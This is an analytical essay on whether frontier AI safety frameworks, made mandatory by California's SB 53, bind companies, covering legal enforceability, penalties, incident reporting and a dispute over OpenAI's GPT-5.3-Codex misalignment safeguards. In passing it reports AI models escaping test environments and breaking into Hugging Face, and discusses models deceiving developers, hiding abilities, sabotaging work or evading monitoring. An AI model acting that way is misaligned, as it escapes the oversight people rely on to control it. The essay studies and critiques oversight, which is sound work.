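# Are mandatory frontier AI safety frameworks binding commitments or cheap talk?

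## Safety frameworks, and what makes a promise binding

The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) define frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced existing models. Which models qualify therefore changes as the technology improves. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta are among the companies that build frontier models.

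A safety framework is a document in which a frontier AI company sets out how it tests its models for catastrophic risks and what it will do if the results are bad. The risks are mainly help with biological or chemical weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, and AI systems that escape human control. Anthropic calls its document the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI calls its the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind calls its the Frontier Safety Framework. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) uses the term "frontier AI framework".

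Companies began publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. Since January 2026, SB 53 has required the largest developers to publish one and comply with it. How much this requirement changed depends on what the companies wrote and on the long-established law courts use to decide when a company is liable for statements about its own conduct.

### The if-then clause

Most frameworks are built around a conditional promise. As a 2024 Carnegie Endowment primer describes it, if a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and must delay release or further development until it does. In the primer's example, if a model could walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the developer must make sure that a determined user cannot get that help from it. The developer must also guard the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone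 who steals them can undo its training to refuse. Such promises appeal partly because people can agree on them while disagreeing about how near the danger is. Those who think it remote expect the promise to require little more than some testing.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains clauses of this kind at two levels. A model reaches "High" for biology and chemistry if it gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. OpenAI then requires safeguards against misuse before it releases the model. A model reaches "Critical" if, for instance, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI then promises to "halt further development" until it has specified the safeguards and security controls such a model needs.

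Applying a clause like this takes considerable judgment. Nobody can run the decisive experiment, in which novices try to make and release a weapon, so developers use substitutes such as biology questions or laboratory tasks with harmless materials. Some set their alert thresholds low to leave a margin. *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, separates the threshold at which a capability becomes dangerous from the threshold at which the risk remaining after safeguards is acceptable. Tests can at least help determine whether a model has crossed the capability threshold. The developer must then decide whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, in OpenAI's phrase, which is much more a matter of opinion. OpenAI makes this decision itself. An internal advisory group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership accepts or rejects it, and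 a committee of the board oversees the decision.

### From company policy to statute

METR, a research organisation that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. Anthropic published the first version of its policy on 19 September that year, and OpenAI (2023) followed with a beta version on 18 December. Google DeepMind had a framework by mid-2024. The three differed in firmness from the start. The Carnegie Endowment primer pointed out that Google DeepMind chose safeguards case by case, while the other two tied particular safeguards to particular capability levels. If safeguards were not ready in time, Google DeepMind would pause "or implement additional protocols", which is a much easier promise to keep.

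In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France in early 2025. They agreed to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard could keep the risk below those thresholds. Under the agreement, it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. But the text describes the commitments as voluntary and provides for no inspector or penalty.

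Four more companies joined later. In December 2025, about ten months after the deadline, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published frameworks. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six signatories that had published none, among them Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. So most signatories kept their promise, and those that did not faced no formal consequence. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, cite research which found that companies had also kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. They did best on marking AI-generated content and worst on securing model weights, which if-then clauses depend on.

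Legislators then built rules around the safety frameworks that companies had invented. Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer can show compliance by signing a code of practice that obliges it to supply a framework to the EU's AI Office. California requires developers by law to publish a framework and comply with it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, says that under California's approach companies design their own risk management and public bodies check their claims about it. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws.

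The two companies with the longest-standing frameworks responded by keeping two sets of documents. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a "voluntary safety policy". In May 2026, OpenAI designated a new document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), as its framework under the California law. It kept its Preparedness Framework, which covers practices that go beyond legal requirements. The promise to halt development at the Critical level, as worded above, comes from the Preparedness Framework. In the new document, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels, to implement "appropriate" mitigations, and to estimate risks "where appropriate and practicable". OpenAI writes that the two documents together describe its practices, so a lawyer could argue that they should be read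 together, but their separation leaves that open to dispute.

### Cheap talk and binding commitments

Cheap talk is a message that takes no effort or sacrifice to send and that nobody can check or punish. The sender may be sincere, but the listener can't tell from the message, because an insincere sender could have said the same thing just as easily. A promise is a binding commitment when outsiders can establish that it has been broken and breaking it would leave the promisor worse off than keeping it.

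Let G be what a company gains by breaking its promise, p the chance that someone establishes the breach, and L what the company then loses in fines, damages, customers and reputation. Under the second definition, the promise binds a company that cares only about money if p × L is greater than G. Suppose the company would gain $20 million by breaking its promise and releasing a model a month early, and that one in four such breaches is established. The promise then binds only if the company would lose more than $80 million when caught.

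Most safety frameworks fall somewhere between the two definitions, as OpenAI's clause did when a model triggered it. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model at that level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. Eleven days later, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models meant for release. The company's largest planned run of that kind was still on hold, and new monitoring was adding roughly 20% to the computing cost of the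 work it covered. On 3 September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as the company's first model to reach the Critical level.

These were real sacrifices, and a company that regarded its framework as empty words would hardly have made them voluntarily. But the clause was not OpenAI's only reason to slow down, because another of its unreleased models had recently broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. The halt was also only partial, since training and evaluations of Astra could continue if they met the new controls. OpenAI wrote the standard for a Critical model, judged for itself when it had met that standard, and announced in the same month that it would revise the framework. Anyone who had taken "halt further development" to mean stopping all development had no obvious place to complain.

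### The legal vocabulary

A developer that sincerely promises in March to test every model has not made a false statement if it changes its mind in June. Contract law enforces promises, but a policy on a company's website rarely forms a contract with the people who read it. Plaintiffs therefore tend to look within the promise for a claim about the present or the past, such as "we test every model" or "our safeguards are in place". Under SB 53, by contrast, failing to follow the framework is itself a violation.

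Lawyers call a statement actionable when it is specific and important enough for a court to hold its maker liable if it is false or misleading. Praise or aspiration too vague for a reasonable person to rely on is called puffery, and is not actionable. "Safety is at the heart of everything we do" is puffery, but "We completed our biological-weapons tests before releasing this model" is a factual claim that could be actionable if false. Whether phrases such as "robust safeguards" are actionable is disputed, and can depend on the context and on what else the company said.

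The statement must also be material, meaning important enough to influence a reasonable investor's or consumer's decision. A small error in the number of test questions probably would not be material, but a claim that the tests took place might well be, at least if customers chose the product for its safety or a scandal would hurt the share price.

A half-truth is literally true but misleads because of what it leaves out. "Outside experts tested the model" is a half-truth if those experts had only an afternoon to test it and reported that the safeguards failed. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that, under the main federal rule against securities fraud, investors can sue over half-truths but not over pure silence. So where no law requires disclosure, a company may face less legal risk if it publishes nothing on a subject than if it publishes only some of the facts.

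Securities fraud requires scienter, a knowing or reckless state of mind. Scienter is often the hardest element to prove because the evidence is in internal messages and meetings. Investors who sue must include facts in their complaint that point strongly to scienter before they can demand the company's files.

Securities law protects investors, and it can be enforced by the Securities and Exchange Commission or by people who lost money buying or selling shares because of a false statement. Buyers of newly offered shares have an easier path, since they can generally recover from the company for a material falsehood in its registration statement without proving that it acted knowingly or recklessly. Consumer protection law protects buyers and the wider public, and the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general enforce it. They generally don't have to prove intent, because it is usually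 enough that the statement was likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters. California's version, the Unfair Competition Law, covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and both the attorney general and some private plaintiffs can sue under it.

Safety frameworks fit awkwardly into both, because the people with the most at stake are the possible victims of an AI-assisted attack, who may not own shares in the developer or have ever used its product.

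### Six questions for judging a commitment

A commitment can fail at several points, and strength at one does not make up for weakness at another. Six questions help find the weak point, though a given dispute may depend on only one or two of them.

1. Is there a legal duty behind it? The duty may be to keep the promise, as under SB 53, or only to avoid misleading people about it. Where a company keeps a legal framework and a voluntary policy side by side, the answer can differ from one document to the other.

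2. Is it specific enough to be false? Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the best, Anthropic's, was 34%. That is a demanding yardstick for a young field, and the scores measure documents rather than conduct. The finding about wording is harder to explain away: most companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" even for steps as serious as pausing development. Precision is possible. One of OpenAI's thresholds for AI self-improvement is a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

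3. Can a breach be found out? Most of the evidence is inside the company. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke out, because it had underestimated what the model could do. The public knows this because OpenAI admitted it. Independent audits, whistleblowers and compulsory incident reports are ways of depending less on such admissions. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that companies had published fuller frameworks, but that these sometimes still lacked numerical thresholds and genuinely independent audits.

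4. Does someone have the right and the motive to sue? The two often come apart. An advocacy group may be eager and have no standing. An attorney general may have clear authority but few specialist staff and a long list of other cases. Shareholders usually acquire their motive when the price falls, which for a catastrophic risk could be very late.

5. Does the penalty exceed the gain from breach? SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. Set against the $20 million gain in the example above, one such fine would not deter even if detection were certain, so the work would fall to repeated violations, other lawsuits or damage to the company's reputation.

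6. Can the promisor simply rewrite it? METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since 2023, five of them from between February and July 2026. Revision is not evasion in itself. Thresholds that a company wrote for the models of 2023 go out of date, and the Seoul signatories reserved the right to change their approach provided that they explained why. Stelling and colleagues found, however, that some revisions had weakened commitments without a clear justification, and outsiders cannot easily tell adaptation from retreat when a company keeps no record of its changes. Anthropic (2026) publishes marked-up comparisons with its recent versions, which helps. Timing matters too: a company that can raise a threshold in the week its model reaches it has kept most of its freedom.

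## California's SB 53: what the law makes enforceable

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill from the same senator, Scott Wiener. Its most important provision for safety frameworks, section 22757.12(a), requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for its frontier models, according to the enacted text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The words "comply with" turn a company's own policy into a legal duty, so skipping a promised test is unlawful even if the developer misled nobody.

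A company counts as a large developer if it has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning, and if it and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Companies that pass only the computing threshold have the lighter duties of publishing basic facts about each model, reporting serious incidents and not misleading the public about catastrophic risk. But the penalty clause covers only large developers, so smaller companies cannot be fined under the act for breaching these duties. Trade groups opposed the revenue test, arguing that a small company could build a dangerous model and pointing to the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

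### Ten subjects, no minimum

The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects. Three form the if-then core: the thresholds for deciding that a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the mitigations that follow, and the review of both before the developer releases a model or uses it extensively in-house. The other seven are the use of outside assessors, internal governance, the incorporation of national and international standards, the security of unreleased model weights, the response to critical safety incidents, the risks of using models internally, and the revision of the framework itself.

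A framework that left out one of the ten required items would break the law. Beyond that, the act prescribes no threshold, test or safeguard. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025), explained shortly before the final votes that developers would only have to describe "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. A developer could write that it engages outside assessors where it considers this useful, which describes an approach but is almost impossible to violate. If the developer instead promised that an outside laboratory would test every model for three weeks before release, the attorney general could enforce that promise.

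The bill was once stricter about content. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's earlier analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), shows that the July 2025 version would have required developers to describe their protocols "in specific detail", including what they would do when a model reached each threshold. That version did not contain the words "comply with", but it required developers to "implement" their protocols, which a court might have read in much the same way. By September, legislators had made the duty to follow the document explicit and relaxed the rules on its content.

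The attorney general could still argue against an empty framework. The act directs courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes, and the legislature's findings call for "standardized, and objective reporting". A judge could decide that a sentence with no content does not count as a description, but it would be hard to build a first lawsuit on that argument.

### Four enforceable wrongs

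Suppose a developer's framework promises that it will test every new model for help with biological weapons before release. The developer could then incur a penalty in four ways:

- It fails to publish or submit a required document, such as the report that must accompany each new model.
- It fails to comply with its framework, for example by releasing a model without running the test.
- It makes a materially false or misleading statement, for example by announcing that it ran the test when it did not.
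- It fails to report a critical safety incident.

The report on each new model connects these duties. In it, a large developer must summarise the risk assessments it carried out under its framework, their results, how far outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to meet the framework's requirements. A developer that skipped the biological test must therefore admit the omission, leave a gap that a careful reader may notice, or commit a further violation by claiming to have run the test. The report is a much better check on specific promises than on vague ones. Developers also don't have to publish one for a model that stays inside the company.

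SB 53's ban on misleading statements covers anything a developer says about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, even outside its framework and other official documents. The ban could therefore cover a blog post about a voluntary policy. Anthropic and OpenAI each keep a voluntary policy alongside their legal framework. If either claimed to have followed its voluntary policy when it had not, the claim could violate SB 53 even if breaking the policy did not.

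The attorney general might argue that the voluntary policies are legally binding too. The act defines a frontier AI framework as documented protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and both voluntary policies seem to fit that description. The companies would presumably reply that the law requires one framework and that they have designated it, a reading the text also supports.

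### Good faith excuses statements only

The act exempts a statement made "in good faith" that "was reasonable under the circumstances". Both conditions must hold, so a sincere but careless claim is not protected. More importantly, the exemption applies only to the subdivision on misleading statements. The duty to comply, which is in a different subdivision, has no such exemption.

Suppose a software fault silently skips half of a developer's biological tests, and the managers, who see a report marked complete and have no reason to doubt it, announce that testing has finished. The developer probably has a defence for the announcement, but it has none for the missing tests, because it promised to run them and did not. The attorney general would not have to prove scienter, which a securities fraud case requires. The developer's honesty might reduce the fine, which depends on the "severity" of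 the violation, a term the act does not define.

However, a developer can write a good-faith defence into its framework. If it promises only "reasonable efforts" to test each model, an honest mistake may not be a breach. OpenAI's promise to estimate risks "where appropriate and practicable" has a similar effect, because the attorney general would have to show that an estimate was both appropriate and practicable, and OpenAI knows far more than the state about these technical questions.

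### Rewriting and redacting

A developer may change its framework at any time. If the change is material, the developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. No official has to approve the change, and the act sets no standard for an adequate justification.

The 30 days also run from the change, which leaves a gap between changing a framework and having to publish the change. Suppose a framework forbids the release of any model that scores above a threshold on a biology test. A new model exceeds the threshold on 1 June. The company raises the threshold on 2 June, releases the model on 3 June and publishes the revised framework on 2 July. It could argue that it complied throughout. The attorney general could answer that an unpublished framework cannot replace a published one, since the act requires the developer to publish the framework it follows. I expect that answer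 would appeal to a judge, but the act's wording does not settle the matter.

The rule still has some force. A justification that misstated the company's reason could itself be a misleading statement, and nothing in the act says that a later revision excuses an earlier breach.

Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. If a company redacts the test score at which it promised to halt a release, outsiders can't tell whether it kept that promise. The attorney general could still seek the original in an investigation, so redaction hinders public scrutiny more than a lawsuit.

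### One enforcer and an uncertain fine

Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is capped at $1 million per violation. The act contains no rule for counting violations. If a developer promised four tests for each model, skipped all of them for two models, and kept both on the market for 90 days, a court could count one violation, for a maximum fine of $1 million. It could also count one violation per model, for a maximum of $2 million; one per skipped test, for $8 million; or one per model per day, for $180 million. Fortune (2026) reported that penalties could run into the millions depending on the severity and duration of a breach, but the act mentions only severity.

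SB 53 does not authorise courts to stop a release, so the attorney general would need to use another law to seek an injunction. The obvious candidate is the Unfair Competition Law, which allows injunctions against unlawful business practices. SB 53 expressly preserves remedies under existing law. A private plaintiff might also sue under the Unfair Competition Law, arguing that the attorney general's exclusive authority covers only SB 53's own penalty. But private plaintiffs must have lost money or property because of the unlawful practice, and few people could show such a loss from an untested model before it caused harm.

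### What counts as a catastrophe

All these duties concern "catastrophic risk", which the act defines narrowly. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of three things:

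- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The condition about human oversight narrows the definition considerably. In the July draft, the list of dangerous capabilities included assisting in a cyberattack. Under the enacted wording, a $2 billion cyberattack might fall outside the definition if a criminal gang closely directed the model throughout. A developer can still cover such attacks in its framework, but the act may not require it to.

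Developers must report any "critical safety incident", which the law defines even more narrowly. The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. Theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to model weights counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the same condition applies to loss of control over a model. Deception by a model counts without any harm, but only if the model uses deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

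A foreign intelligence service could therefore copy the weights of the world's most capable model without creating a reportable incident, so long as nobody was hurt. Developers don't have to report most losses of control, for the same reason. A model that exploits a software flaw to escape its test environment has not necessarily deceived anyone, and damage to computers or data is not bodily injury.

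In late July 2026, within seven months of SB 53 taking effect, two models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes days later. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that none of these incidents triggered the law. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California officials said the Hugging Face hack did not meet the reporting threshold. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, then asked the state to extend it to models in training or evaluation, and to cover conduct that could break through another organisation's security and expose its confidential information.

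A developer can breach its framework even in an incident it does not have to report, if it failed to provide monitoring or containment that the framework promised. Such an incident can also lead to litigation. LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the hack in November.

A developer has 15 days from discovering a qualifying incident to inform the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Because the 15 days start at discovery, poor monitoring may give a developer a later deadline. Members of the public can also file reports, through the portal linked from Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, but the office is only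 required to review reports from developers.

### What the bill lost

Wiener's vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. It would also have created a state board for frontier models and allowed fines of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train a model, rising to 30% for repeat offences. After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report favoured transparency backed by independent checks. SB 53 drew on that report, but legislators cut the bill back over the summer.

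| | July 2025 draft, with committee amendments | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audit | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Highest fine | $10 million, for repeated violations that were knowing and dangerous | $1 million |
| Fine for an unknowing, harmless violation | Up to $10,000, with 30 days to correct a first one | Up to $1 million, depending on severity |
| Theft of model weights | Always reportable | Reportable if it causes death or injury |
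| Loss of control | Reportable if it causes death, injury or property damage | Reportable if it causes death or injury |
| Model first reaches a danger threshold | Reportable | Not reportable |
| Assessments of risk from internal use | Published | Summarised confidentially for the state |
| Good-faith exception for statements | None | Included |

According to the September committee analysis, the changes were meant to address opponents' concerns. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, describes them as a weakening that followed lobbying by the technology industry. However, the draft's $10 million maximum fine applied only to a developer that had knowingly created a serious danger at least twice, and the enacted cap for an accidental breach that endangered nobody is a hundred times the draft's. Business groups objected to a possible $1 million fine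 for a paperwork error and asked for at least 60 days to correct mistakes.

Losing the audits probably mattered more than losing the higher fine. Each year, an independent auditor would have checked whether the developer had substantially complied with its protocol. The auditor would also have listed any passages too unclear to check and sent the attorney general a summary of the findings. A developer could still have written vaguely, but the state would have had a yearly record of where it did so. The main objection was that few qualified AI auditors existed, which is why the draft delayed the requirement until 2030.

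### Employees as a source of evidence

Without auditors, the state depends heavily on people inside the companies to report problems. SB 53 bars developers from silencing or punishing a "covered employee" who reports a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe what they report, and must report it to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person within the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

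The whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The July draft also protected contractors and unpaid advisers working on catastrophic risk. The final law therefore excludes many of the outside specialists whom developers hire to attack their models and find weaknesses. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports criticism that late amendments had narrowed eligibility in this way.

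"Illusion" is too strong for employees, though, because an older California law, Labor Code section 1102.5, already protects those who report violations of the law. SB 53 confirms that this protection covers staff outside the narrow category. Before 2026, an engineer who revealed that a company had ignored its own safety policy might not have been reporting anything illegal, a gap the governor's expert group had identified. Breaking the framework now violates state law, so the older law can protect that engineer. The older law does little for contractors, and its value depends on whether the framework is specific enough for a violation to be clear.

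### Duties without routine inspection

Anthropic supported the bill, arguing that it would make companies publicly accountable for their commitments, with fines for those that fell short. In its letter to the committee, it warned that competition could otherwise push developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, since it already published a framework and the law would hold its rivals to a similar practice. But the argument doesn't depend on Anthropic's motives, because a developer can more easily keep an expensive promise if its competitors can't quietly drop theirs. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) also emphasises that companies choose their own standards but must then follow them.

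Critics reply that a duty means little if nobody checks whether companies perform it. In July, when the audits were still in the bill, the committee compared self-assessment to letting students grade their own exams. Under the enacted law, the Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and confidential summaries of internal risk, the Department of Technology recommends updates to the definitions, and the attorney general can sue. None of them is required to check routinely whether developers follow their frameworks. The incident reports are exempt from public records requests, and the public will get only anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027. After the law's first year, Ziosi and colleagues still defended its approach of trusting companies and verifying their claims, but concluded that California needed stronger evaluation and fuller information about serious incidents.

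Outsiders have done some of the checking by comparing what companies promised with what they published. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI disputes. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in September the group complained that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing. Outsiders can spot a missing document, but they usually have no public evidence when a company runs a test badly. After the February allegation, the attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws, but would neither confirm nor deny any investigation.

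## OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex: a dispute over an ambiguous clause

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. It was the first model that the company treated as "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. A model at that level removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this, according to the safety report released with the model, the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). But the company could not rule this out, because the model was its first to pass the thresholds on all three of its hacking benchmarks.

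Within days, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, and therefore the law. It argued that the model's High rating for cybersecurity triggered safeguards against misalignment, in case the model deceived its developer, hid its abilities or sabotaged work. OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the safeguards applied only to models that combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

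This was the first public allegation that a developer had breached SB 53's duty to comply with its own framework. That duty has no good-faith exception, so OpenAI would need its reading of the clause to be correct, not just sincere.

### The clause and the column beside it

The framework presents each capability level in a table with columns for the capability, the associated risk and the safeguards. For High cyber capability, the disputed entry in the safeguards column requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment", described in Appendix C.2, for "large-scale internal deployment". That entry does not mention autonomy, but in the risk column OpenAI warned that, "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", a model able to get past its sandboxing or monitoring could undermine the company's ability to track every other risk.

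In the system card, OpenAI extended that condition to the safeguards, writing that it had meant to require them only "when High cyber capability occurs 'in conjunction with' long-range autonomy".

This reading has some merit. The safeguards are meant to reduce the risk described beside them, and their column heading calls them "risk-specific" guidelines. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI says it chooses safeguards by first working out how harm could plausibly happen in a particular deployment. If a model must be able to act alone for long periods to cause the harm, the safeguards seem unnecessary for a model that can't.

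The rest of the document makes OpenAI's reading less plausible. OpenAI wrote other limits into the safeguards column, where the misuse entry applies "for external deployment" and the misalignment entry applies to large-scale internal use. It could have added an autonomy condition there too. Appendix C.2 is a bigger problem, because it lists several ways to satisfy the misalignment requirement, and one is to show that the model lacks autonomous capability. If OpenAI's reading were correct, that option would be pointless for cybersecurity, since a model without autonomy would never have faced the requirement.

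A separate table on long-range autonomy also calls for a misalignment safeguards report if a model has High capabilities in any tracked category. This seems to support the Midas Project's reading, but the table lists only "potential" responses, and OpenAI could argue that the entry applies only to models that already have long-range autonomy.

Most outside readers who commented publicly sided with the Midas Project. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that had co-sponsored SB 53, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. Zvi Mowshowitz's *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* (2026) reached the same view. Zach Stein-Perlman's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025) is more useful evidence because it appeared ten months before the dispute. He thought High cyber capability would "probably" trigger misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment. So the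 Midas Project's reading was natural, though a careful reader could have some doubt about it.

The clause governs only how OpenAI's own staff use a model, although much of the argument was about its release to customers. OpenAI's developers said the Codex team had used early versions to debug the model's training and manage its deployment. Any breach could therefore have begun before the release on 5 February. But the framework doesn't define "large-scale", and the attorney general would have to show that the internal use had reached that scale while SB 53 was in force.

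### How a court might read it

SB 53 requires courts to construe the act liberally, but it gives no rule for interpreting the frameworks that companies write under it. A judge would have to apply rules from related areas of law.

The natural starting point is the clause's ordinary meaning. Under California's Civil Code, courts must read the words of a contract in their ordinary and popular sense, and give effect to every part of the document if they can. Both rules help the Midas Project, the second because OpenAI's reading gives part of the appendix no effect. A drafter's private intention counts for much less than what the words convey. OpenAI's account of its intention would carry more weight if drafts or internal guidance from 2025 showed that staff already understood the clause that way. The attorney general could ask for such records in an investigation.

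If the wording is still uncertain after that, a court applying contract law reads it against the party that caused the uncertainty. That reasoning fits this case well because OpenAI wrote the clause alone, had ten months to correct it, and could have amended it under SB 53 by publishing the new text and a justification. The Midas Project similarly argued that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

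But a framework is not a contract, and the state would be seeking a penalty. Courts are reluctant to punish people under unclear rules, because people are entitled to fair warning of what the law forbids. That objection is weaker when the defendant wrote the rule, but it still applies. Companies also have a reason to promise less if they know judges will resolve every doubt against them. Mowshowitz, who thinks OpenAI broke its framework, accepts that a penalty would punish the company for making a good commitment and for admitting it hadn't met that commitment.

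OpenAI would prefer a court to defer to any reasonable reading by the developer. In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), the US Supreme Court held that judges may defer to a federal agency's reading of its own regulation, but only if the regulation is genuinely ambiguous and the reading is reasonable, draws on the agency's expertise and reflects its considered judgment rather than a convenient explanation after the event. In the document announcing the model's High rating, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous. An agency also answers to the public in a way that a company selling a product does not.

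Employee benefit plans are a closer private comparison. Under *Firestone v. Bruch* (1989), a court decides for itself what such a plan means unless the plan gives its administrator discretion to interpret it. Under OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group, the internal committee that reviews models, makes the final decision on whether the framework covers a model. The group is also responsible for assessing whether safeguards are sufficient, but the framework doesn't expressly authorize anyone to interpret the safeguards column.

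OpenAI could fall back on a broader power in Appendix B, under which its leadership makes all final decisions, "including accepting any residual risks". If that power covers this clause, the company could override the framework and still comply with it. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* (Coggins, Daniell and colleagues, 2025) had reached a similarly bleak conclusion about the framework after examining which actions it requires and which it only allows or encourages. A judge would probably resist so broad a reading of Appendix B, because it would leave SB 53's duty to comply with almost no effect on OpenAI.

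The Midas Project has the better case on the text alone. But OpenAI's reading is arguable enough to make this a risky first lawsuit for the attorney general, particularly since a judge might feel much less confident about the underlying technical question.

### Judging autonomy without a test

Under either reading, the dispute depends largely on whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy, and the practical difference is who has to prove it. Under the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI could have met the requirement by showing that the model lacked this ability, but it had to do so before using the model widely inside the company. Under OpenAI's reading, the requirement never applied to a model without the ability, so the attorney general would have to prove that the model had it.

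OpenAI was poorly placed to establish it. The company acknowledged that it had no robust way to test for long-range autonomy or to set a threshold for it. It relied on proxy tests and the judgment of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, whose members OpenAI's leadership appoints. The system card names one proxy, Terminal-Bench, which tests how well a model completes tasks through a computer's command line. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 77.3% on version 2.0, up from 64% for its predecessor. Without a published threshold, outsiders can't tell what score would have worried OpenAI.

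The other evidence is mixed. Under the framework's demanding definition, the model must be able to carry out something like an entire cyberattack without human direction, including deceiving people where necessary. Working alone on a program for several hours would not be enough. The security company Irregular tested the model on multi-stage attack scenarios, and its *Model Evaluation* reports that the model completed none of them. The model often made partial progress but could not keep its reasoning coherent across the stages or adapt when an early assumption proved wrong. This is good evidence for OpenAI, since we would expect a model without long-range autonomy to fail in these ways.

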